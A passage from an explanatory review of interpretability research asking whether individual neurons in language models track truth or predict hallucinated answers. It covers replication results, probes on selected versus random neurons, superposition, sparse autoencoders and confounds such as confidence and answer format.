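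MedGemma's BioASQ list also shares three neurons with Gemma's TriviaQA list. One of them, neuron 4,146 in layer 16, is on Gemma's BioASQ list too, which makes it the best candidate for a neuron that matters across question sets. Cavus and colleagues didn't suppress it on its own to see what it does. The overlap is less surprising than it would be in an unrelated model, because MedGemma comes from the same family as Gemma and has the same layout of layers and neurons.

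A classifier can still work on another question set when the neurons differ. These are the results for Gemma:

| Trained on → tested on | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA → BioASQ | 0.868 | 78.1% |
| TriviaQA → NQ-Open | 0.721 | 65.3% |
| BioASQ → TriviaQA | 0.626 | 50.2% |
| BioASQ → NQ-Open | 0.646 | 50.0% |
| NQ-Open → TriviaQA | 0.684 | 62.2% |
| NQ-Open → BioASQ | 0.809 | 54.0% |

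The NQ-Open classifier reached 0.809 on BioASQ without using any of the neurons the search picks for BioASQ, so at least two separate sets of neurons carry information about false answers to biomedical questions.

On the other two sets, the BioASQ classifier still ranks false answers above true ones somewhat better than chance, but its cut-off is so badly placed that its balanced accuracy is no better than guessing. A developer would need labelled examples from the new set to move the cut-off.

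### How far the Gemma results go

Individual figures in this study are less precise than they look. The NQ-Open detector scored 0.628 in one run and 0.702 in another, a difference that Cavus and colleagues call slight. Their TriviaQA diagnostics also come from a second run, which had an AUROC of 0.820. The reported gap over guessing is 0.404, although 0.820 minus 0.5 is 0.320.

Besides comparing their AUROC gaps with the original accuracy gaps, Cavus and colleagues write that the original figures come from a different model family, but the figures match those that Gao and colleagues reported for Gemma-3-4B. The fairer comparison, by balanced accuracy, extends to the other question sets if one uses the detectors trained on TriviaQA in both studies:

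| Tested on | Original accuracy, equal numbers of true and false answers | Balanced accuracy in the replication |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 76.9% | 71.2% |
| NQ-Open | 70.7% | 65.3% |
| BioASQ | 71.0% | 78.1% |

The replication did worse on two sets and better on one. When trained and tested on the same set, MedGemma's detectors were slightly weaker than Gemma's, with AUROCs of 0.735 on TriviaQA, 0.955 on BioASQ and 0.612 on NQ-Open. Both models are small and closely related, so the instability might differ in a Llama or Qwen model.

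The suppression results are harder to square with the name "hallucination neuron". Cavus and colleagues multiplied the activations of the selected neurons by 0, 1 or 2 and graded the answers to 500 questions, using five random seeds. If the neurons caused false answers, suppressing them should have raised accuracy, but it fell:

| | H-neurons suppressed | Normal | H-neurons doubled | Random neurons |
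|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 47.2% | 49.6% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 47.7% | 48.6% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

In Gemma, suppressing the H-neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, or 12 questions out of 500. Intervening on random neurons from the same layers lowered it by 1.4 points, or 7 questions. In MedGemma, intervening on random neurons changed accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as suppressing the H-neurons, and in the opposite direction. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the H-neurons have a significant effect beyond the random baseline, but their significance test compares suppressing the H-neurons with the normal model, not with intervening on random neurons.

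Doubling the activations also lowered accuracy, so any disturbance may do some harm. The neurons may instead make the model more likely to answer, as Gao and colleagues concluded. Suppressing them would then produce more refusals, which Cavus and colleagues count as wrong. Reporting refusals separately would help distinguish these explanations, as would testing unrelated abilities, which the researchers name as the most important follow-up.

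### Four hundred weak signals

Near-copies explain why one neuron can replace another. A signal can also spread across many neurons that each carry a tiny amount of information, with different errors that cancel out when a detector adds up the neurons' activations.

Suppose a neuron's activation averages 0.1 standard deviations higher on true answers than on false ones. If its activations follow a bell curve, its AUROC is Φ(0.1/√2) = 0.53, which is barely better than guessing. Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. Summing k such neurons with independent noise multiplies the difference between true and false answers by k but the noise by only √k, so the separation becomes 0.1 × √k standard deviations.

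| Neurons added up | Separation (standard deviations) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 2.00 | 0.92 |

A detector can therefore reach an AUROC of 0.92 even if every neuron in it looks useless on its own. Searching this model for a unique set of truth neurons would be futile, because any set of 400 would do equally well.

Real neurons are not independent. If the noise in each pair of neurons in the example had a correlation of just 0.01, the AUROC for 400 neurons would drop from 0.92 to 0.74, and adding more neurons could never raise it above 0.76. A detector's score can therefore stop improving after a few hundred neurons, even though most of the model's neurons remain unused.

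### Selecting neurons before the answer begins

Derogar Odolou and colleagues tested selected neurons against random ones over a wide range of set sizes. Their method, NeuroActiSep, reads the neurons at the last token of the prompt. In the notation used earlier, with z_j for the activation of neuron j, gate_j for its gate value before the SiLU curve and w_j for its output vector, the score is

score_j = |average of (z_j − gate_j) before false answers − average of (z_j − gate_j) before true answers| × length of w_j.

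If z_j − gate_j averages 0.64 before false answers and 0.04 before true ones, and the output vector has a length of 1, the neuron scores 0.60. The researchers also tried subtracting the up value, or the product of the gate and up values, instead of the gate value. Subtracting the gate value worked best in two of three models and nearly best in the third. The researchers didn't report results for the activation alone, so it isn't clear whether subtracting anything helps.

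The score doesn't account for how much a neuron's activation varies among answers of the same kind. A difference of 0.60 gives an AUROC of 0.92 if the standard deviation is 0.3 and only 0.53 if it is 6, but the score is the same in both cases. Ranking by this score may therefore put some neurons with large but noisy activations near the top.

To select neurons, Derogar Odolou and colleagues built 4,000 pairs of questions from CounterFact for each of three models. Each pair has one question the model answered truthfully and one it answered falsely. Both questions concern the same type of relation but different facts, which stops the method from picking neurons that only recognise a type of question, such as those about birthplaces. The researchers left out facts that a model got right under some wordings and wrong under others, and limited each type of relation to at most a tenth of the data.

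They then kept as many neurons as there are numbers in the model's residual stream, roughly 4,000. This made for a fair comparison with a probe on the residual stream, but it is also hundreds of times more than the nine or so H-neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. These are the AUROCs of linear probes on held-out CounterFact questions:

| What the probe reads | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
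| Highest-scoring neurons | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random neurons (average of 50 draws) | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Variable but low-scoring neurons | 0.600 | 0.577 | 0.568 |
| Lowest-scoring neurons | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |
| Residual stream after the last layer | 0.797 | 0.727 | 0.736 |

The random neurons did slightly better than the selected ones in every model. The score is still informative, because the lowest-scoring neurons were almost useless, but taking only the top scorers brings no benefit once a set is this large. Most top scorers are in the later layers, where the researchers suggest they may carry overlapping information. Randomly drawn neurons come from all the layers, so their errors may cancel out better.

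### What carries over from CounterFact

Derogar Odolou and colleagues next used the neurons from CounterFact to detect false answers on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, training a new classifier on each dataset. This is an easier test than reusing an old classifier unchanged, since a neuron can switch from predicting true answers to predicting false ones without worsening the result.

| Probe | TriviaQA: Mistral | TriviaQA: Qwen | TriviaQA: Llama | TruthfulQA: Mistral | TruthfulQA: Qwen | TruthfulQA: Llama |
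|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, selected neurons | 0.802 | 0.742 | 0.768 | 0.737 | 0.671 | 0.744 |
| Linear, residual stream | 0.762 | 0.720 | 0.749 | 0.711 | 0.682 | 0.736 |
| Small neural network, selected neurons | 0.843 | 0.833 | 0.830 | 0.769 | 0.701 | 0.761 |
| Small neural network, residual stream | 0.826 | 0.839 | 0.820 | 0.746 | 0.709 | 0.752 |

The neurons did better than the residual-stream probes in nine of the twelve comparisons, though usually by a small margin. On TruthfulQA, the scores varied by 0.014 to 0.039 between parts of the data, so most of the differences there could be noise. The residual-stream probes read only the last layer, which isn't always the best layer. When the researchers used CounterFact to choose the best layer and limited the neurons to layers up to that point, the neural networks that read neurons were ahead on TriviaQA in all three models,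 but only by 0.002 to 0.010.

These results give little evidence about whether the selected neurons are special. On CounterFact, random sets of this size, which are chosen without using any dataset, did slightly better than the selected ones. The main comparison on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA doesn't include random sets of about 4,000 neurons, so it can't show whether selection helped.

The researchers compared each small set of selected neurons (the top 4, 8, 16 and so on up to 256) with 250 random sets that had the same number of neurons in every layer. On TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat the random average at every size in every model, and the margin was largest for the smallest sets. A linear probe on just 16 selected neurons did better than one on the entire last-layer residual stream.

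Selection worked less well on TruthfulQA. The selected neurons were ahead only up to 64 neurons in Mistral and, slightly, up to 128 in Llama. In Qwen they were never ahead. CounterFact and TriviaQA test plain facts, whereas TruthfulQA tests misconceptions, so the best few neurons for one kind of error may not be the best for the other.

### How many random neurons it takes

*Readable but Not Controllable* reports a similar pattern for medical questions. Neurons selected from a single layer clearly outperformed random ones only in sets of fewer than about 50, and the advantage was gone by about 300. In Llama-3.1-8B, 500 random neurons reached an AUROC of 0.859, compared with 0.863 for 500 selected ones and 0.815 for the whole layer of 14,336. The whole layer may have done worse because a probe with thousands of inputs has more weights to estimate from the same data.

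Part of this result may reflect which of the four pooled question sets a question came from, rather than whether an answer was false. This applies to both the random and the selected neurons, since the activity of almost any group of neurons should differ between a multiple-choice exam question and a yes-or-no question about a research abstract. For PMC-LLaMA, the random neurons scored 0.763, no better than the baseline. The Llama result is better evidence because it is well above the baseline.

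In the same study, the list of top neurons depended heavily on how researchers measured each neuron. They ranked the neurons first by the size of each neuron's contribution relative to the layer's output, as in the H-neuron search, and then by the SiLU gate value alone. The two top-50 lists shared one to four neurons, although probes using the two measures had nearly equal AUROCs.

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found a larger gap between selected and random neurons. They use "neuron" to mean a single coordinate of the residual stream rather than a feed-forward unit. They ran their probes on correct and false texts from three datasets rather than on the model's own answers. The average AUROC was 0.919 with 100 selected coordinates and 0.840 with 100 random ones. It rose to 0.933 with 200 selected coordinates, close to the 0.950 with all of them. But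 when they split the data five ways and took the top 20 coordinates each time, only four appeared in all five lists.

The results from the four studies fit together roughly as follows:

| Study and model | Units read | Selected | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | about 9 neurons | 70.1% accuracy | 56.1% accuracy |
| Lee and colleagues, average of three models | 100 coordinates | 0.919 AUROC | 0.840 AUROC |
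| *Readable but Not Controllable*, Llama-3.1-8B | 500 neurons | 0.863 AUROC | 0.859 AUROC |
| Derogar Odolou and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | about 4,000 neurons | 0.753 AUROC | 0.768 AUROC |

The studies differ in their questions and methods, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. But selecting neurons helps less as the sets grow, as we would expect if many neurons carry weak, partly overlapping signals.

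Lee and colleagues suggest that a few H-neurons might cause false answers while many later neurons merely reflect the H-neurons' state, which would let a probe read the signal almost anywhere. This is possible, but their support for it is weak. They say H-neurons were selected for their causal effect, but Gao and colleagues selected them with a classifier and tested their effects afterwards. In experiments by Cavus and colleagues, those effects were hardly larger than those of random neurons.

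### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested a huge number of spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared to respond by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on the insides of AI models has similar problems.

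If none of the 348,160 neurons in Gemma 3 4B had anything to do with truth, about 17,400 would still pass a test at the usual 5% level by chance, so it is easy to mistake irrelevant neurons for ones that track truth. The detectors described here avoid this error because researchers test them on new questions, where neurons that passed by chance lose their advantage.

Testing on new questions doesn't help when several explanations fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as the deeper problem. In the example with neurons A and B, more data would show more precisely that both work, but it wouldn't single out either as the true location of the signal. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit instead of an arbitrary one. For H-neurons, this would mean publishing each selected neuron with its near-copies, and how often each appears when the search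 is repeated.

The paper also proposes comparing a trained network with copies whose weights are random. The researchers tested this on BERT, an older language model, by training probes on each layer to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes trained on 100 versions of the network with random weights.

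A network with random weights has learned nothing about films, but it still turns different words into different vectors. A probe can learn that the vectors for "dull" and "awful" go with negative reviews. Its success then reflects the words in the review rather than anything the network learned.

The same could happen with false answers, because the questions a model always gets wrong probably mention more obscure names than those it always gets right. To check, researchers could keep the trained model's answers and their true–false labels, run the same texts through networks with random weights, and repeat the entire search in each. The p-value would be

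p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (1 + number of random networks).

If the trained model's detector scored 0.81 and three of 100 random networks matched it, p would be 4/101, or about 0.04. The size of the difference also matters, because if the random networks averaged 0.75, most of the detector's advantage over guessing would come from the text itself. None of the studies of truth neurons or H-neurons discussed here seems to have run this test.

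Researchers can also randomise only part of the network. In a test on place names, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* kept a small model's trained token vectors and randomised the layers above them. The token vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates, and a probe still recovered about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did significantly better than the random ones only towards the end of the network. For H-neurons, partial randomisation would show how much the feed-forward layers add to what the model already stores about each word.

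## Can a single neuron stand for a concept such as truth?

A single neuron can stand for a concept, and several studies from 2026 report that most neurons have one main function. But the reported functions are things like adding the name "John" or detecting the *Titanic*, not telling true statements from false ones.

### Five features in two neurons

A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to a single thing and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. A well-known polysemantic neuron, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave what became the standard explanation for such neurons. If a network needs to store more features (properties of the input, such as being in French) than it has neurons, it can give each feature a direction that runs across several neurons. They called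 this superposition.

They trained a tiny network to squeeze five features into two numbers and then recover them. When every feature was nearly always present, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, and at 90% it stored all five, with their directions arranged like the corners of a pentagon. If the two numbers were the activations of two neurons, and the features had these made-up names, each feature would produce the following activations:

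| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French text | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| True statement | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Cooking | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Legal text | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Computer code | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Both neurons are polysemantic, but a later layer can detect a true statement by computing 0.31 × neuron 1 + 0.95 × neuron 2. The result is 1 for a true statement, 0.31 for French text or cooking, and −0.81 for legal text or code, so a cut-off at 0.35 leaves only the true statement.

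The scheme fails when features occur together. A French recipe produces activations of 0.19 and 0.59, for which the formula returns 0.62, so the later layer would wrongly classify the recipe as a true statement. If each feature is present 10% of the time, independently of the others, two or more occur together only 8% of the time. If each is present 50% of the time, that rises to 81%, so superposition works well only for rare features.

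Neuron 2 would also look like a truth neuron in a study that used only trivia questions, because the study would never test it on cooking or code. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how much of their toy model carries over to real networks. But if real networks do work like this, researchers should look for the direction that represents truth instead of looking for truth in single neurons.

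### The turn to learned features

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) looked for superposition in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained probes to detect over 100 features, limiting each probe to at most k neurons. If a probe with k = 1 does well, one neuron carries most of the information about that feature. In the early layers, they found features such as the phrase "social security" spread over several polysemantic neurons. In the middle layers, broader features, such as whether a text is Python code, seemed to have dedicated neurons.

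They studied factual features of people, such as gender and occupation, but not truth. They also explained why it is hard to determine what a neuron responds to. A probe for politicians trained on politicians' names and random words may find a neuron for people in general, while one trained only on the names of politicians and other people may find a neuron for anything political. They concluded that nobody could yet prove a neuron monosemantic.

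Other results from 2023 were more discouraging. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* described neurons in short sentences, and warned that some might stand for many concepts, or for one that humans have no word for. Cammarata, who started the project, writes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. Separately, Anthropic researchers scored the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0.

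Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. For a vector x from the model, it computes

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc), then x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre,

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The numbers in f are the learned features, and x̂ is the attempt to rebuild x from them. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b so that x̂ stays close to x while few features are active. In the toy example, a successful autoencoder would turn the two polysemantic neurons into five features, one of them for true statements.

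*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) says that sparse autoencoder features may be more monosemantic than neurons (closer to representing one concept each), and used language models to write explanations for millions of them. Researchers also built transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output from its input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still holds that directions in a model's activity may carry more meaning than individual neurons do.

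### The return to neurons

In January 2026, Arora and colleagues argued that earlier comparisons between neurons and learned features had been unfair. To represent neurons, researchers had used the numbers in a feed-forward layer's output vector, which already mixes the contributions of all the layer's neurons. Using the neurons' activations instead made the sets of units needed for a task about a hundred times smaller. A better attribution method closed the remaining gap between neurons and sparse autoencoders.

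The task was choosing the right verb form, as in "the parents are". To test a set of neurons, the researchers held all other neurons at their average activation and measured how much of the model's preference for the right form survived:

faithfulness = (preference with only the set working − preference with nothing working) / (normal preference − preference with nothing working).

If the three preferences were 3.8, 0.5 and 4.0, the faithfulness would be (3.8 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5), or 0.94. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 200 neurons gave a nearly perfect score. So a model can do a simple task with few neurons, but this doesn't mean that each neuron has a simple meaning.

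In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles" and estimated that about 90% of poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Many neurons that look polysemantic, meaning that they seem to have several unrelated meanings, developed from a single meaning. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

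The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says it depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still count. The *Titanic* neuron, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so it could be counted as having one job or three.

There is a good reason to count the two signs separately. When the gate is well open, the activation is close to gate × up, and

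gate × up = ¼(gate + up)² − ¼(gate − up)².

With a gate of 3 and an up value of 2, this is 6.25 − 0.25 = 6. With an up value of −2, it is 0.25 − 6.25 = −6. A strong positive activation therefore needs an input along the sum of the neuron's two reading vectors, and a strong negative one needs an input along their difference. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) points out that these two directions are nearly at right angles, so largely unrelated inputs produce the two signs. The score that Gao and colleagues used to find H-neurons ignores the sign, so it can combine two separate functions into one number.

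Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many learned features are essentially individual neurons. In 13 transcoders, features that closely matched a single neuron typically made up about half of all feature activity in the later layers. These features were also the most reproducible. When the researchers trained a transcoder with a million features twice from different random starting points, only about 22,000 features appeared in both runs, which is close to the layer's 20,480 neuron poles.

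At their strongest activations, neurons were about as coherent as learned features, but across their whole activation range they were noticeably more mixed. Gemma 3 4B used three polysemantic neurons to represent the colour red, rather than one neuron specific to red, while the transcoder had features specific to red.

The most relevant test for truth neurons used 1,500 two-word phrases. Selected neurons could distinguish texts containing a given phrase from texts without it almost perfectly, with an average AUROC of 0.988. But the text that activated each neuron most strongly almost never contained the phrase, whereas the matching transcoder features responded most strongly to their phrase in 75.6% of cases. So a neuron can be an excellent detector of something even when detecting it isn't the neuron's main function, and an AUROC of 0.8 for a set of H-neurons is weak evidence that the main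 function of any of them is to detect falsehood. A simple check would be to look at which ordinary texts activate the H-neurons most strongly.

### How many neurons a model needs

Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, published more systematic measurements in November 2026. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. This type of model splits its feed-forward layers into blocks called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. For every token, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.

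They also sorted each neuron's strong activations by how other neurons cause and use them. Most neurons had a single role, or one that far outweighed the rest, though some were polysemantic. From a short description of a neuron, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it. This test was fairly easy because the other passages were random text. A description like "statements about medicine" would score well even if the neuron responded only to false statements about medicine.

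Average loss can also rise only slightly when a model becomes much less accurate about facts, because most words in a text don't depend on knowing a particular fact. Suppose the loss averages 2.0 per token, and one token in a thousand depends on a fact. If the correct word became 150 times less likely at each of those tokens, the loss on them would rise by about 5, but the average would rise by only 0.005, or 0.25%. The neurons that matter for true answers could therefore be among the 92.2%.

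In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply to Goodfire, inneratom-ai (2026) asked how the number of neurons changes with the size of the model. The study covered 23 open models of 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed still went up about twentyfold. The number rose with size in all four families of ordinary (non-expert) models:

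| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The reply also found that Goodfire's 7.8% figure leaves out an expert that is active on every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% if all of them are ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the model sorts tokens between experts. Grouping the tokens with a standard clustering method instead made the neurons look almost as selective.

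These results are consistent with the claim that most neurons have one job, since a model could use 286,000 neurons at once and each could still have a clear role. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% estimate separately. Still, fully explaining one answer from a large model would involve far more neurons than the few dozen in a typical list of truth neurons. It is also unclear how far these results apply to the leading companies' closed models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), another reply, accepts the findings and expects at least some of them to carry over.

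### Facts without a truth neuron

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the residual stream. They used the J-lens, a tool for reading out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. The J-lens averages, over many positions in text, how small changes at a layer affect what comes later (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). With this tool, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

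One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the answer "John" both for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic if judged by what activates it, but its output is the same each time. Because it helps the model answer truthfully in two unrelated fields, computer security and religion, it would look like a subject-independent truth neuron on a test made up of those two questions.

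Arora and colleagues found a similar case among 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" One neuron is active just before a state capital is named, and changing its activation could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most questions. The neuron has a large effect on accuracy here because "Austin" is right and "Texas" is wrong. But it promotes capitals, so it would lower accuracy if the question asked for the state.

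A truth neuron also has only one output vector, so it can't directly push towards "Canberra" on one question and "Paris" on the next. When a model answers in its own words, a general truth neuron would have to work through later layers, for example by sending a signal that makes them suppress a familiar but wrong answer. But in the two-option format, a neuron could push towards "A" with a positive activation and towards "B" with a negative one.

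A model can also give true answers without any such signal. Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. With invented numbers, three neurons might affect the scores for the capital of Australia like this:

| Neuron | Adds to "Canberra" | Adds to "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|
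| Australia | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Capital cities | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Parliaments | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Total | 3.5 | 2.2 |

If these are the only two answers, "Canberra" has a probability of 79%. Removing the capital-cities neuron lowers this to 62%, and removing the parliaments neuron as well lowers it to 50%. Each neuron has an interpretable role, and together they produce a true answer, but none of them represents truth. The same process would produce a false answer if the model had learned the wrong associations.

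The search by Li and colleagues should exclude most neurons of this kind, because a neuron had to help on at least 40% of the questions to be selected, and few questions in TruthfulQA are about capitals. The remaining neurons must do something more general, such as tracking truth or handling the answer format.

A model might also represent truth without having a neuron for it. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream but not among feed-forward neurons, partly because the stream needs much more compression and because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If Linsefors is right, each feed-forward neuron could represent a single concept while truth exists only as a direction in the stream to which many neurons contribute.

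### Searching the neuron atlases

The example neurons in these studies respond to or add people, places, phrases, numbers and positions in a line of text. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found neurons for apology and distress in Gemma 3 27B, which are the closest examples to an inner state. None of the examples is a neuron for truth, falsehood, error or doubt. A truth neuron could still exist, because the examples are a tiny selection chosen to illustrate other points. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons, and if Cammarata's shares held there, between 18,000 and 37,000 poles would not yet be understood.

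An atlas, a database that describes every neuron in a model, is a better place to look. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) released one for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and Goodfire has published its own. No published study seems to have looked up the known truth neurons or H-neurons in either atlas, although researchers have searched for both kinds of neuron in Llama-3.1-8B.

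The descriptions can mislead. The one for the "John" neuron doesn't mention John, because it is based on what activates the neuron, not on what the neuron adds. A description that mentions falsehood could also mislead, since the neuron may respond to the word "false" or to the language of fact-checkers, but not to a false statement such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia".

Researchers could then test whether any promising neurons detect false statements without training on labelled answers. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, did this for harmful text, choosing neurons by their descriptions, their outputs and the passages that activate them most. The neurons generally performed better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. False statements would probably be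 harder to detect because they may differ from true ones by a single name, whereas harmful text often has a recognisable vocabulary.

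## Do these neurons track truth, or something that goes along with it?

Truth neurons and H-neurons may respond to something that merely accompanies a true or false answer. The main candidates are the answer's format and the model's confidence, recall of facts, tendency to comply and intention to answer honestly. Fairly simple experiments could test each candidate, but researchers have run few of them on the neurons themselves.

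### Confidence

Li and colleagues used only questions that the model answered correctly, so a neuron that strengthens whichever answer the model already prefers would pass their selection. This is an inference from their procedure, and nobody seems to have tested it.

Suppose a "sharpening" neuron makes the gap between the two answers' scores 1.5 times as wide, while a genuine truth neuron adds 0.4 to the correct answer's score. On one question the correct answer is ahead by 0.8, and on another it is behind by 0.8. The correct answer then has these probabilities:

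| | Neither neuron | Sharpening neuron | Truth neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question the model gets right | 69% | 77% | 77% |
| Question the model gets wrong | 31% | 23% | 40% |

The two neurons differ only on the question the model gets wrong, and Li and colleagues discard such questions. Some of them would make a good test, because a model may choose a popular misconception even when it has learned the correct answer.

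Some neurons regulate confidence. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied "entropy neurons" in the last layer of models with up to 7 billion parameters. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible tokens. These neurons have long output vectors that point in directions that hardly affect any token's score. They change the model's confidence through the final normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes the scores.

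In a simplified example, the stream is (3, 1, 0). The first two numbers determine the scores for "Canberra" and "Sydney", and no token uses the third. The model divides the stream by its length, 3.16, and multiplies the result by 5, which gives scores of 4.74 and 1.58 and a probability of 96% for "Canberra". If an entropy neuron adds 4 to the third number, the length becomes 5.10 and the scores shrink to 2.94 and 0.98. The probability of "Canberra" drops to 88%, but "Canberra" is still the model's answer.

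In GPT-2 Small, one entropy neuron slightly worsened correct predictions but reduced the penalty when the model was confident in a wrong token. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) later confirmed the mechanism in GPT-2 Medium. Removing that model's three strongest confidence neurons changed its entropy much more than how well it predicted text.

Confidence can't explain everything Li and colleagues found. A neuron that only rescales the scores changes the probability of the correct answer but not which answer ranks first. It could contribute to the average 22% fall in that probability, but not to the 18.84-point drop in accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B.

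This explanation is more plausible for H-neurons. An entropy neuron that is most active when the model is confidently wrong would help predict false answers. Its long output vector would also make it more likely to be selected by Gao and colleagues' search, which favours neurons with large contributions. Researchers could check whether any H-neurons are in the last layer and have output vectors that barely affect the tokens' scores.

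Confidence may also show up across many neurons. *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?* (2025) recorded Qwen3-4B's neurons while the model worked on competition mathematics, and used the number of active neurons to approximate measures of confidence such as entropy. Responses with similar entropy could have quite different sets of active neurons, so which neurons were active carried further information.

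A more direct approach is to hold confidence fixed and vary correctness. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, did this with sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, they compared confident wrong answers to MMLU questions with confident correct ones, and uncertain correct answers with confident correct ones:

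| Features more active on | Number |
|---|---|
| uncertain answers only | 700 |
| wrong answers only | 255 |
| both | 102 |

So a model can carry a signal of error that isn't just low confidence, but that signal seems to have little effect on accuracy. Suppressing the features for wrong answers one at a time changed accuracy by only 0.03 points on average. Suppressing 55 of the features that responded to both error and low confidence raised it from 61.9% to 63.0%.

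The groups also depend on the cutoff between confident and uncertain answers. Patel and colleagues compared the most confident quarter of answers with the least confident quarter. When they split the answers at the median instead, only 7.5% of the 255 features stayed in their group, and most of the others also responded to uncertainty.

The choice of questions also matters. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that probes of the residual stream clearly beat uncertainty measures based on the model's output on TruthfulQA, but only tied with them on standard question sets. TriviaQA, which Gao and colleagues used to find H-neurons, is closer to the standard sets, so good detection on it is weak evidence that H-neurons track anything beyond uncertainty.

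*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the direction for a model's stated confidence was at right angles to the direction for its accuracy. A neuron could therefore track the model's stated confidence without tracking whether its answers are correct.

### The answer format

Truth neurons may only help the model choose a letter, whatever the options are about, like the neurons Yavuz found.

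One way to check is to repeat the search with free-form answers, using the probabilities of "Canberra" and "Sydney" instead of "A" and "B". TruthfulQA isn't ideal for this because its answers are often whole sentences, whose probabilities depend heavily on length and wording. Short facts like those in CounterFact would work better.

Researchers could also have the model read a bare statement, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia", and compare each neuron's activation with its activation on "Sydney is the capital of Australia". A neuron that only helps the model choose an answer letter should show no consistent difference. Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, because a neuron might distinguish true from false only when the model has to answer. Asking the model to label the statement "True" or "False" would bring back the original problem, because a neuron might only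 help the model choose between those two words.

Letter choice can't explain H-neurons, because Gao and colleagues found them using free-form answers.

### Recall and familiar names

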